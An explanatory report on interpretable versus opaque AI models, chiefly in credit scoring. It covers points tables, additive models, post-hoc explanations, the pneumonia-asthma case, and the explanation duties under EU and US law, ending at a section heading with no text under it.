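# Black-box versus glass-box AI: what transparency, controls and evidence of benefit can deliver to users

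## What black-box and glass-box AI are, and who the users are

A black-box model is a computer model that turns inputs into outputs in a way too complex for a person to follow, even though people can see both. A glass-box model is simple enough that a person can read exactly how each input affects the output. Banks, hospitals, courts and online platforms use both kinds to help decide who gets credit, how doctors treat a patient and what people read. An organisation that runs a model has to answer questions about it, and different people need to know different things.

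Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a model used the applicant's income, age, address and credit record to estimate the chance of default, and the estimate was above the bank's limit. The loan officer who typed in the data needs to know what each field means and whether to trust the estimate in this case, since the applicant may have started a better job last week and the model has no field for that. The applicant wants to know which facts counted against them, whether those facts are right, and what would lead to a different answer next year. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes a typical refusal letter, which lists a low credit score, high debt relative to income and too little collateral. That is roughly what the applicant needs, and US credit law requires something like it. The same letter would be of little use to an auditor from the financial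 regulator, who wants to know how the model treats applicants in general, what data it learned from, and whether women and men with the same record get the same answer.

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguished six roles around a machine learning system, using a loan application as one of their scenarios. Creators build the system, operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make the decision. Decision-subjects are the people affected by that decision, data-subjects are the people whose records trained the model (here, earlier borrowers), and examiners audit the system. One person can hold several roles. A loan officer at a small lender may both operate the system and make the decision, while at a large bank senior staff set the rule and the officer passes on the result. In regulation and procurement, the organisation that builds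 a system is called its provider, and the one that uses it on or for people is called its deployer. An affected person is anyone the system helps make a decision about, even if they never operate it.

A person's role predicts what they want to know but is a poor guide to what they can understand, and *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticised role-based schemes for conflating the two. A loan applicant may be a statistician, and a loan officer with twenty years' experience may never have seen a regression. A deployer can therefore use the reader's role to decide what an explanation should include, and then word it to suit what the reader already knows.

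### A points table and a neural network

A glass-box model can be very small. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns points tables from data. One of these tables uses just five lines to predict loan default from credit records that the scoring company FICO released.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Months since last credit inquiry: value missing (stored as −8) | −4 |
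| Months since last credit inquiry: 0 or less | +2 |
| Satisfactory accounts: 12 or fewer | +2 |
| External risk estimate: 70 or less | +3 |
| External risk estimate: 79 or less | +3 |

A second table turns the total into a risk of default.

| Score | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 6.7% | 13.2% | 18.2% | 24.4% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 75.5% | 86.8% |

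For example, an applicant with an external risk estimate of 68 meets both of the last two conditions, which adds six points. Having ten satisfactory accounts adds two more, and an inquiry this month adds another two, so the total is 10 and the risk is 86.8%. With thirteen satisfactory accounts, the total would be 8 and the risk 75.5%. Anyone can work this out without a calculator. The risks in the second table come from the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−(s − 5)/m)), where s is the score and the printed risks imply an m of about 2.65. Each extra point therefore multiplies the odds of default by about 1.46 at any score.

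Lenders have long used such scorecards. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) quotes a finance author who calls the format attractive "because it's so easy to explain and use".

Even this table is not fully transparent. Six of its ten possible points depend on the external risk estimate, a score calculated elsewhere. The officer can follow every step of the sum without knowing why that estimate was 68. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and *decomposable* if a person can understand what each input, parameter and step means. The points table is simulatable, but it is not fully decomposable because its most heavily weighted input is unexplained.

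Lipton also warned against assuming that a model is easy to understand because of its type. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. A readable weight is also not necessarily a fact about the world. In Lipton's example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The two points for having few satisfactory accounts need the same caution, because they reflect a pattern among past borrowers, and opening three new accounts may not improve anyone's ability to repay.

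At the other end of the range is a large neural network. It also uses only arithmetic, multiplying inputs by weights, adding the results and passing them through simple curved functions, layer after layer. A developer can print every weight, though a large language model has billions of them. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, observed that developers usually have these values and are often the first to ask for an explanation anyway. The weights interact, so no single one has a fixed effect, and the abstract patterns that a network learns seldom map onto individual weights. A network that returns the same loan score for the same applicant every time is just as hard to follow as one whose output varies, so chance is a side issue, although Debevoise attributes part of the difficulty to it because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time.

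### Where opacity comes from

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that a company keeps proprietary. Either way, a person cannot see how a decision came about. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin estimates that if staff mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error, and a defendant who cannot inspect the calculation will have difficulty finding it.

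Owners have reasons to keep their models secret. Rudin points to profit, since a company that charges per prediction could lose its business to a simple published rule. Tomsett and colleagues mention lenders' worry that applicants will game a model they understand. Lipton gives this worry some support, noting that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before.

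The third source of opacity is the person trying to understand the system. Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, holds that a system is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time, when that person does not know the elements that would explain it. Which elements a person needs to know depends on their job. A bank teller has to know what type of value goes into the income and date-of-birth fields and which output to pass on, while an engineer has to find and alter the variables in between. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes this dependence on the person in its definition, so one model can be a glass box for its developers and a black box for the public.

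It is clearer to use "black-box" and "glass-box" for the structure of a model and "opacity" for what a given person cannot see. A secret points table is then a glass-box model that is opaque to everyone outside the company. Defining "black box" by what a person can see matches experience, but it makes the term useless for sorting models, because every model is a black box to somebody.

Complexity, secrecy and a reader's lack of training each need a different remedy. If a model is too complex to understand, a deployer can choose a simpler one or compute explanations for it. If a model is secret, its owner can publish it or open it to an auditor bound by confidentiality. A reader without training needs a clearer explanation, or an adviser who can go through it with them. If a bank answers an applicant's complaint by releasing the weights of its neural network, the model is no longer secret,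 but the applicant understands no more than before.

### Transparency, interpretability, explanation, contestability

Researchers have never agreed on the vocabulary. In 2016, Lipton criticized papers for claiming their models were interpretable without defining interpretability. He argued that the term covered at least two separate ideas: transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), gave the definition that later authors repeat most often, the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They added that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Tomsett and colleagues later attributed explanations and transparency to the system, and interpretability to the person who gains something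 from them.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, sets out four requirements for an explainable system. The system must supply evidence or reasons for its outputs (*explanation*), the intended reader must be able to understand them (*meaningful*), they must correctly reflect how the system produced the output (*explanation accuracy*), and the system must operate only where its designers meant it to and with enough confidence (*knowledge limits*). The third principle is the most useful because the report separates it from the accuracy of the decision. A bank can wrongly refuse a good borrower and truthfully report how its model got there, or correctly refuse a bad risk and give a reason that played no part. Most researchers call explanation accuracy faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation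 matches what the model actually computed.

Later attempts to define interpretability and explainability have not brought agreement. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) tie interpretability to *how* a model decided and explainability to *why*. Lawyers give the same words other meanings.

| | Transparency | Interpretability |
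|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Understanding the mechanism by which the model works | An umbrella term for transparency and post-hoc explanation |
| Tomsett and colleagues | How much a system reveals about its workings and training data | How much a person gains from what the system provides, and can use |
| Debevoise | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or its products | How understandable and helpful the output is to its user |
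| Afroogh and colleagues | Internal logic fully visible and comprehensible; a synonym for "glass box" | Developers and domain experts can understand the model directly |

These differences matter in contracts. If a supplier promises a "transparent" lending system, a one-line notice that AI is in use would meet Debevoise's definition, but only a glass-box model would meet that of Afroogh and colleagues. It is safest to define transparency broadly, as any disclosure about a system (that it is in use, what it is for, how its makers built and tested it, how it reached an output), and to ask each time which disclosure is being offered. An explanation is narrower. It tells a particular person, for a purpose, why a system produced a particular output.

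Contestability is a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it overturned, so it depends on the institution as much as on the model. According to Lipton, an explanation that supports contestability must present clear reasoning based on claims that evidence could prove false, and there must be some way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they fail. "Your file shows two delinquent accounts" meets the first condition because the applicant can produce bank statements to dispute it, whereas "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria" gives them nothing to disprove. Even in the first case, the statements are of little use unless someone at the bank has the power to reopen the file.

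### Explaining a whole model and explaining one output

A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs, and a local explanation gives the reasons for a single output. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate local explanation with a rejected loan application and link global explanation to the search for bias. This distinction roughly matches the one between the applicant and the auditor.

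People can read both global and local explanations directly from a glass-box model. The printed points table is a global explanation, and applying it to one applicant gives a local one. A black-box model needs a post-hoc explanation, which a second procedure computes after the fact by probing the model. The best-known procedures for explaining single decisions are LIME, which fits a small linear model around one case, and SHAP, which divides a score among the inputs.

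Rudin argues that explanations produced by this second route "must be wrong", because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. An explanation can reproduce most of a model's outputs while calculating them differently. Her example is the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race at all beyond its correlation with those two factors.

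This is a sound warning about imitations, but it goes too far as a claim about every post-hoc explanation, because a partial statement can still be true. A counterfactual explanation, for example, states which changes to the input would have changed the decision, such as "The model would have approved this loan if the applicant's income had been £3,000 higher." This leaves out nearly everything about the model, but the bank can verify it by running the model once more.

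Debevoise also defends black-box systems by comparing them with people. A loan officer cannot say exactly how much each factor weighed either, it argues, and the law requires only the main reasons. That standard is fair, but the argument assumes a machine can meet it. Debevoise grants that a language model's own account of why it gave an answer is almost certainly inaccurate, yet its hiring example supposes a machine that can name its two weightiest factors, without showing that those would be the real ones. Lipton warns against copying the way people give reasons, because admissions officers have cited "leadership" and "originality" for choices that, according to journalists and social scientists, often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

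### Information, controls and evidence of benefit

A deployer can offer people who use or are affected by a system information about it, controls over it, and evidence that it helps them. A control is a setting or action that lets a user change what the system does. Evidence of benefit shows that people are better off with the system than without it. Good information about a system does not necessarily come with controls or evidence of benefit.

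*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) includes a points table that predicts credit card default with 80% accuracy on test data. One line of the table raises the score of anyone who is female. Anyone can read that line, which is an advantage over a neural network, where an auditor would need statistical tests to find the same bias. But reading the line does not remove it or give a woman the bank has refused a way to change the result.

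Users can have control over how an AI system's output is used without having the information they need to exercise it well. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine that with the score themselves. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who doesn't is free to depart from the score but lacks the information needed to decide when to do so. A loan officer who can override an unexplained score is in much the same position.

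A system can have evidence of benefit without offering transparency or controls. Doshi-Velez and Kim name postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that run without giving explanations, and one reason they accept for omitting explanations is long study and validation in real use. Passengers can't adjust the collision-avoidance system either. Lending models seldom come with such evidence. They usually come with a figure for accuracy on past loans, which measures how well a model sorts borrowers whose outcomes the bank already knows. Finding out whether loan officers make better decisions with the model, or whether applicants end up with loans they can repay, requires comparing results with and without it.

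## Deciding who is owed an explanation and what it must contain

A deployer can begin by listing every decision the system influences. A lender's default model most obviously affects refusals, but its score may also set the interest rate, cap the credit limit or send an application to the fraud team. A customer who gets the loan at a worse rate may also have a grievance, which a process that covers only refusals will miss. The deployer then records who is affected by each decision and who has to act on it.

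The facts an explanation must contain depend on its purpose. People may want to understand what happened, correct wrong data, contest the decision or improve their chances next time, while staff and regulators have to supervise the system. To correct an error, an applicant needs the values the bank held ("two missed payments in March"), including any that mattered little. To improve their chances, they need to know something they can change. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a bank telling a refused applicant that it would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant can't act on that, though a lawyer preparing an age discrimination claim would find it very useful.

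The deployer then writes down, in checkable terms, what each explanation must enable. A refusal letter, for example, might need to let applicants name the records that counted most against them, tell whether those records are right, and find the person who can change the decision. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, define explanations as answers to explicit or implicit questions, so a simple way to draft one is to list the reader's questions and answer them. They sort legal duties by who receives the explanation, whether it covers one output or the whole system, and whether it comes before or after the decision. They also note that legal duties are often written for an average customer, so a bank does not have to write a different letter for every reader.

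This step often goes wrong when more than one company is involved. A bank using the points table for loan default, for instance, can't explain most of a bad score unless the supplier of the external risk estimate tells it what went into that estimate. Górski warns that when several firms share the development and running of a system, each may know only its own part. Getting a duty to supply this information into the contract before buying the estimate is much easier than asking for it after the first complaint.

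### Automated decisions under the GDPR

In the European Union, the oldest of these duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), an organisation may make such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, for a contract, or where the law of a member state allows it. Even then, the person can ask for a human to step in and challenge the result.

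Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets the person ask whether an automated decision took place and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information in advance, without being asked. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of their own case, because the phrase "right to an explanation" appears only in the regulation's non-binding preamble.

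Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A credit agency could therefore claim that it only produced a score, and the lender could claim that the employee who signed the refusal made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed most of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Górski describes the ruling, producing the score falls under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. A bank can check whether it relies this heavily on scores by comparing them with its officers' decisions. If officers almost never depart from the score, the bank should assume that Article 22 applies, however it describes the officer's role.

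The most detailed ruling on what an explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court held, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least to explain adequately why it could not. The court that had to enforce this decision did not know what the company had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice.

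The Court answered that the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible to the person who receives it. The Court suggested that one suitable method, though not a compulsory one, could be to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which an organisation can compute without examining the model's internal workings.

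To follow this ruling, the company might tell the customer that it used her payment history, address history and number of recent credit requests, that one unpaid bill from 2023 lowered her score most, and that she would have passed without it. She can then check the bill, which she probably couldn't have found if the company had sent her a formula with forty coefficients instead.

The judgment also makes some earlier national decisions look too generous to companies. According to Górski, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had both held that a company need disclose only aggregate weights (how much each factor counts across all cases). Such weights seem unlikely to show applicants how the company used their own data. An applicant who learns that income has an average weight of 50% still doesn't know whether income, or one bad entry in their credit history,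 decided their case.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union added that national law cannot rule out access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A deployer therefore needs one document ready for the customer and a fuller one for the authority, and a supplier's refusal to share information is a poor excuse to give either of them.

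Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed reworking it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that a compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop this change.

### Consumer credit

Lenders in the EU must also follow a more specific rule, Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it. Consumers have the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of their creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also give the lender their point of view and ask for a review.

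The directive sets a lower threshold than Article 22. A lender owes this explanation whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, however much a loan officer contributed. Górski considers this a clear improvement but finds the required content vague. "Logic" could mean anything from a one-sentence disclosure that the bank used an AI system to a full set of equations. Because the directive's wording is so close to the GDPR's, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling is the best available guide to what the explanation should contain.

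### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties that depend on the recipient. Sovrano and colleagues divide the duties for high-risk systems into three layers. Providers must prepare technical documentation covering the system's design, logic, parameters and performance (Article 11). They must also give deployers instructions on the system's purpose, its limits, how to interpret its outputs and how people can oversee it (Articles 13 and 14). Deployers must explain individual decisions to the people affected (Article 86).

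Article 50 instead requires notice that AI is present. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists duties covering synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and AI that interacts directly with people. A bank whose chatbot identifies itself as a machine has met one of these duties without telling any applicant why their loan application failed.

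In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The person the decision concerns | Already in force |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The credit applicant | 20 November 2026 |
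| AI Act, Article 50 | People who meet AI or its products | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking content from generators already on the market |
| AI Act, Articles 11, 13 and 14, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | Authorities and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products | Authorities and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person the decision concerns | 2 August 2026 on its face, but with uncertain effect |

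Article 86 can apply where the GDPR does not. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure.

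Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that it has no role in credit scoring, which the Consumer Credit Directive covers. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. That is fair for fully automated decisions, but less convincing when a recruiter rejects a job applicant after reading a software-generated ranking. If the recruiter really weighed the ranking against other evidence, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, and Article 86 may be the applicant's only specific right to an explanation.

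It is unclear whether that applicant can use Article 86 today. The European Union's amending regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III but did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 still applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page listed the same date before the amendment.

Article 86 covers high-risk systems, but the rule that classifies the Annex III uses as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already published.

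The transitional rule in Article 111(2) creates a bigger problem. Under the amended version, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. The Act counts deployers as operators, and every system in use today reached the market before December 2027. Read literally, the rule would mean that no deployer yet owes an Article 86 explanation and that an unchanged system could stay exempt for years, although public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The amendment's preamble suggests a narrower reading of the exemption, describing it as a way to let companies keep selling unchanged products without new certification. That purpose has little to do with whether a rejected applicant gets an explanation. The narrower reading seems more sensible, but the literal one fits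 the wording better.

The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows most of the Act applying from August 2026 and the rules for Annex III systems from December 2027. This does not resolve the conflict. The amendment also postponed Article 26, which contains the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case, so until then some people will have no reason to ask for an explanation. Deployers would be wise to prepare Article 86 explanations now, because the GDPR already requires similar material for many decisions and they would otherwise have to defend refusing an explanation by arguing about transitional provisions.

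### Specific reasons in US credit law

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't just cite "internal standards" or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

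The official commentary to the regulation advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal factor, such as the age of a car, because the applicant might not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable without "too short".

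EU law differs mainly on that last point. A letter listing "length of residence" would probably satisfy Regulation B, but a customer in Vienna would not learn from it how the company used her data. A lender that operates in both places can write its explanations to the European standard and use the American rule to check that the reasons are the true ones.

Individual states may add requirements. Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Before then, a deployer with customers in Colorado should check the statute, any implementing rules and any court challenge.

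### Is a true account of the model enough?

Górski argues that even when a bank follows these rules and accurately tells an applicant which inputs lowered their score, the result can still be a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank complies on paper but the applicant gains nothing they can use. He writes that engineers developed most explanation methods to find faults in models, and that the results need translating before a consumer can act on them. He would instead have the bank give a justification that sets out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, then argues from these to the decision.

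Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to give reasons that an appeal court can examine, not describe what happened in her brain. If she relied on an expert, she can't simply report that the expert decided the matter. He thinks the same applies to a bank that buys a credit score. Under European guidance on Article 22, which he cites in support, organisations should explain why they consider each category of data relevant, which a list of weights does not do.

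Górski's evidence is too limited to fully support his conclusion. It comes largely from studies in which lawyers saw the output of technical explanation methods, including passages with the influential words highlighted, and were unsure how to interpret it. Those lawyers were not loan applicants, and highlighted text is very different from a plain sentence about an unpaid bill. His criticism applies well to raw weights and formulas, which the Court of Justice has also rejected as explanations for the public, but less well to counterfactuals. He accepts that some counterfactuals give people something to act on, such as cancelling a credit card.

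He is right that a true account of the model can leave out what matters most for a challenge. "Your postcode lowered your score" may be accurate, but the applicant also needs to know why the bank thinks it is allowed to use postcodes at all, since that is the point they would dispute. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, takes a similar view with a focus on enforcement. BEUC wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as a lack of human oversight, and then complain to an authority. It also wants deployers who refuse to explain to be required to give reasons quickly. This is an advocate's reading, and it goes further than the text of Article 86, which mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

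A justification on its own may not give the model's real reasons. A bank could persuasively justify a refusal by citing income and debt when the model had based it on something else. Górski suggests that language models might draft these justifications from the case file and the output of technical methods, but he admits that the models can invent facts. A fluent letter that cites the right clauses but gives the wrong reasons would be worse than a clumsy letter that gives the real ones, because the applicant would spend their effort disputing facts that did not affect the decision.

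The opposing view is that all this is too much to require of machines. Debevoise's comparison with human loan officers implies that an AI system should have to give only its main reasons, as they do. Regulation B is fairly consistent with this view, since its duty to give specific reasons applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Górski's example of the judge is also consistent with it, because it appeals to what we ask of people.

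Requiring the same explanation for a software decision as for a human one is a good minimum. A bank should not be able to explain less because it uses software, and a standard that no human decision could meet would push lenders back to unrecorded hunches. The same requirement is harder to defend as an upper limit. An applicant can ask a loan officer follow-up questions, and the officer may notice a mistake while answering. A bank that uses a scoring model has to create that opportunity. The model also applies the same rule to every applicant, so a bad criterion that might have affected only one officer's customers can affect everyone who applies.

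A model is also much easier to test than a person. A bank can rerun a model with one input changed, which it can't do with an officer's past decision. When a bank can so easily give a better explanation, people's limited ability to explain their own decisions is a weak reason to withhold it. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling gives some support to this view, since it calls for an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied.

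A refusal letter should first state which factors drove the model's output, then explain why the bank considers those factors relevant and lawful. If the bank can't give that explanation for one of the factors, the fault is in the model or the policy, and rewording the letter won't fix it.

### Minimum content for each recipient

For a lender, the table combines the legal duties with the purposes of an explanation. Some entries go beyond what any single law requires, particularly the justification for contesting a decision and the advice on improving.

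| Recipient | Purpose | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Understand | That an automated system took part and what role it played; the main data it used and how each item affected this decision |
| Applicant | Correct | The values the lender held, where they came from, and how to dispute them |
| Applicant | Contest | The factors that decided the case, why the lender considers them relevant and lawful, and who has the power to reverse the decision |
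| Applicant | Improve | Changes within the applicant's power that would have altered the result, checked by running the model again |
| Loan officer | Supervise single decisions | What each input means, what the system is for, its known weaknesses, and when and how to depart from its output |
| Regulator, auditor or court | Supervise the whole system | Design, logic, data and test results, including material the company regards as a trade secret |
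| Customer talking to a chatbot | Understand | That they are dealing with a machine |

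## Choosing between a glass-box and a black-box model

A lender can read its reasons for refusing a loan directly from a glass-box model but has to compute them afterwards for a black-box one. The choice of model therefore determines how hard most later explanations will be. Whether a glass-box model is accurate enough depends on the data, and a deployer can measure its accuracy before choosing between the two.

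### Points tables, rule lists and short trees

The five-line points table for loan default belongs to the simplest family. An algorithm that builds such tables has to trade accuracy against length, and Rudin writes the trade as a single quantity to minimise:

share of training cases the model gets wrong + λ × size of the model

Size is the number of lines or conditions. When λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a line only if that corrects at least 1% of the cases.

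Rule lists and short decision trees use if-then conditions in place of points. Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years for defendants who are men aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found this list in under a minute and proved that no other list did better on the quantity above. Older tree-building methods pick one condition at a time, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. A bank that found an earlier decision tree too large may have used a poor algorithm.

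All these models group inputs into bands, so applicants aged 39 and 40 can get different scores while applicants aged 40 and 60 get the same one. This reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia and found that bands defined by medical experts lowered the model's AUC by about 0.01. AUC (or AUROC) is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

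### Additive models and how boosting fits them

A generalised additive model replaces the bands with curves. For a loan, it has the form

log-odds of repayment = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each x is an input such as income, and each f is a curve that turns the input into a positive or negative contribution. β₀ is the same starting value for everyone. The logistic function from the points table converts the log-odds to the probability 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Many versions also include terms for pairs of inputs, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a person can read as a coloured grid. In the pneumonia data, for example, risk rose with age among patients without cancer but fell with age among those who had it, a pattern that separate curves for age and cancer could not show.

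The explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, is a modern additive model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it learns its curves. The algorithm starts with the same prediction for everyone and calculates the error for each past borrower. It then fits a very small decision tree to those errors using income alone, and adds a little of the tree's output to the income curve. Next it recalculates the errors and does the same with debt alone, then with missed payments alone, cycling through the inputs many times. The income curve is the sum of all the income trees. The algorithm then looks for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error.

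An explainable boosting machine repeats its training on different samples of the data and averages the results. The variation among those results shows how uncertain each part of a curve is. The finished curves are lookup tables, so scoring an applicant takes only a few additions. Ordinary gradient boosting, used in XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, also adds up small trees, but each tree can mix many inputs, so after several hundred trees nobody can say what income contributed by itself.

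Suppose a lender's additive model has a starting value of 1.2. An applicant's income adds 0.3, her debt subtracts 0.9 and a missed payment subtracts 0.8.

log-odds of repayment = 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.2

That is a 45% probability of repayment, and the lender refuses anyone below 50%. If the curve for missed payments is at zero when there are none, removing hers raises the log-odds to 0.6 and the probability to 65%, so she would have been approved. In the refusal letter, the lender can list debt first and the missed payment second without having to estimate the effect of either. If the missed payment is a clerical error, she also knows that correcting it would change the result.

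The contributions are fixed in log-odds but not in percentage points. The missed payment lowered this applicant's probability by 20 percentage points, but it would lower someone at 95% to 90%, a drop of only five. A letter should therefore not tell every customer that a missed payment lowers their probability by 20 points.

The curves can also come from neural networks instead of trees. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) gave each input its own small neural network and could force a curve to be smooth or to move in only one direction. They report that their model beat other methods in most comparisons. A lender could use the one-direction constraint to ensure that a higher income never lowers an otherwise identical applicant's score.

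### The model that learned asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large US project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. As Caruana and colleagues recount, the researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

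*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that when the team asked its doctors, they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals considered asthma so dangerous for someone with pneumonia that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their death rate.

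The neural networks had almost certainly learned that asthma lowers risk. The team knew several ways to correct them for asthma but had no way to find out what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because they received extra care. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the team could see the weight and change it.

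Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because their data had the same pattern. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the uncorrected model is right for a health insurer predicting how many patients will die under the usual care, but wrong for deciding who gets that care. A deployer therefore needs someone who knows the field to read the model with the decision it will be used for in mind.

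When Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pair terms to 14,199 of the patients, it showed the asthma pattern again. It also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed and which may have the same cause. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, the database's code for "normal or not measured". Nearly any doctor would question the asthma pattern, but a plausible curve with a bad cause could pass the same inspection.

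### Rudin's case for glass-box models

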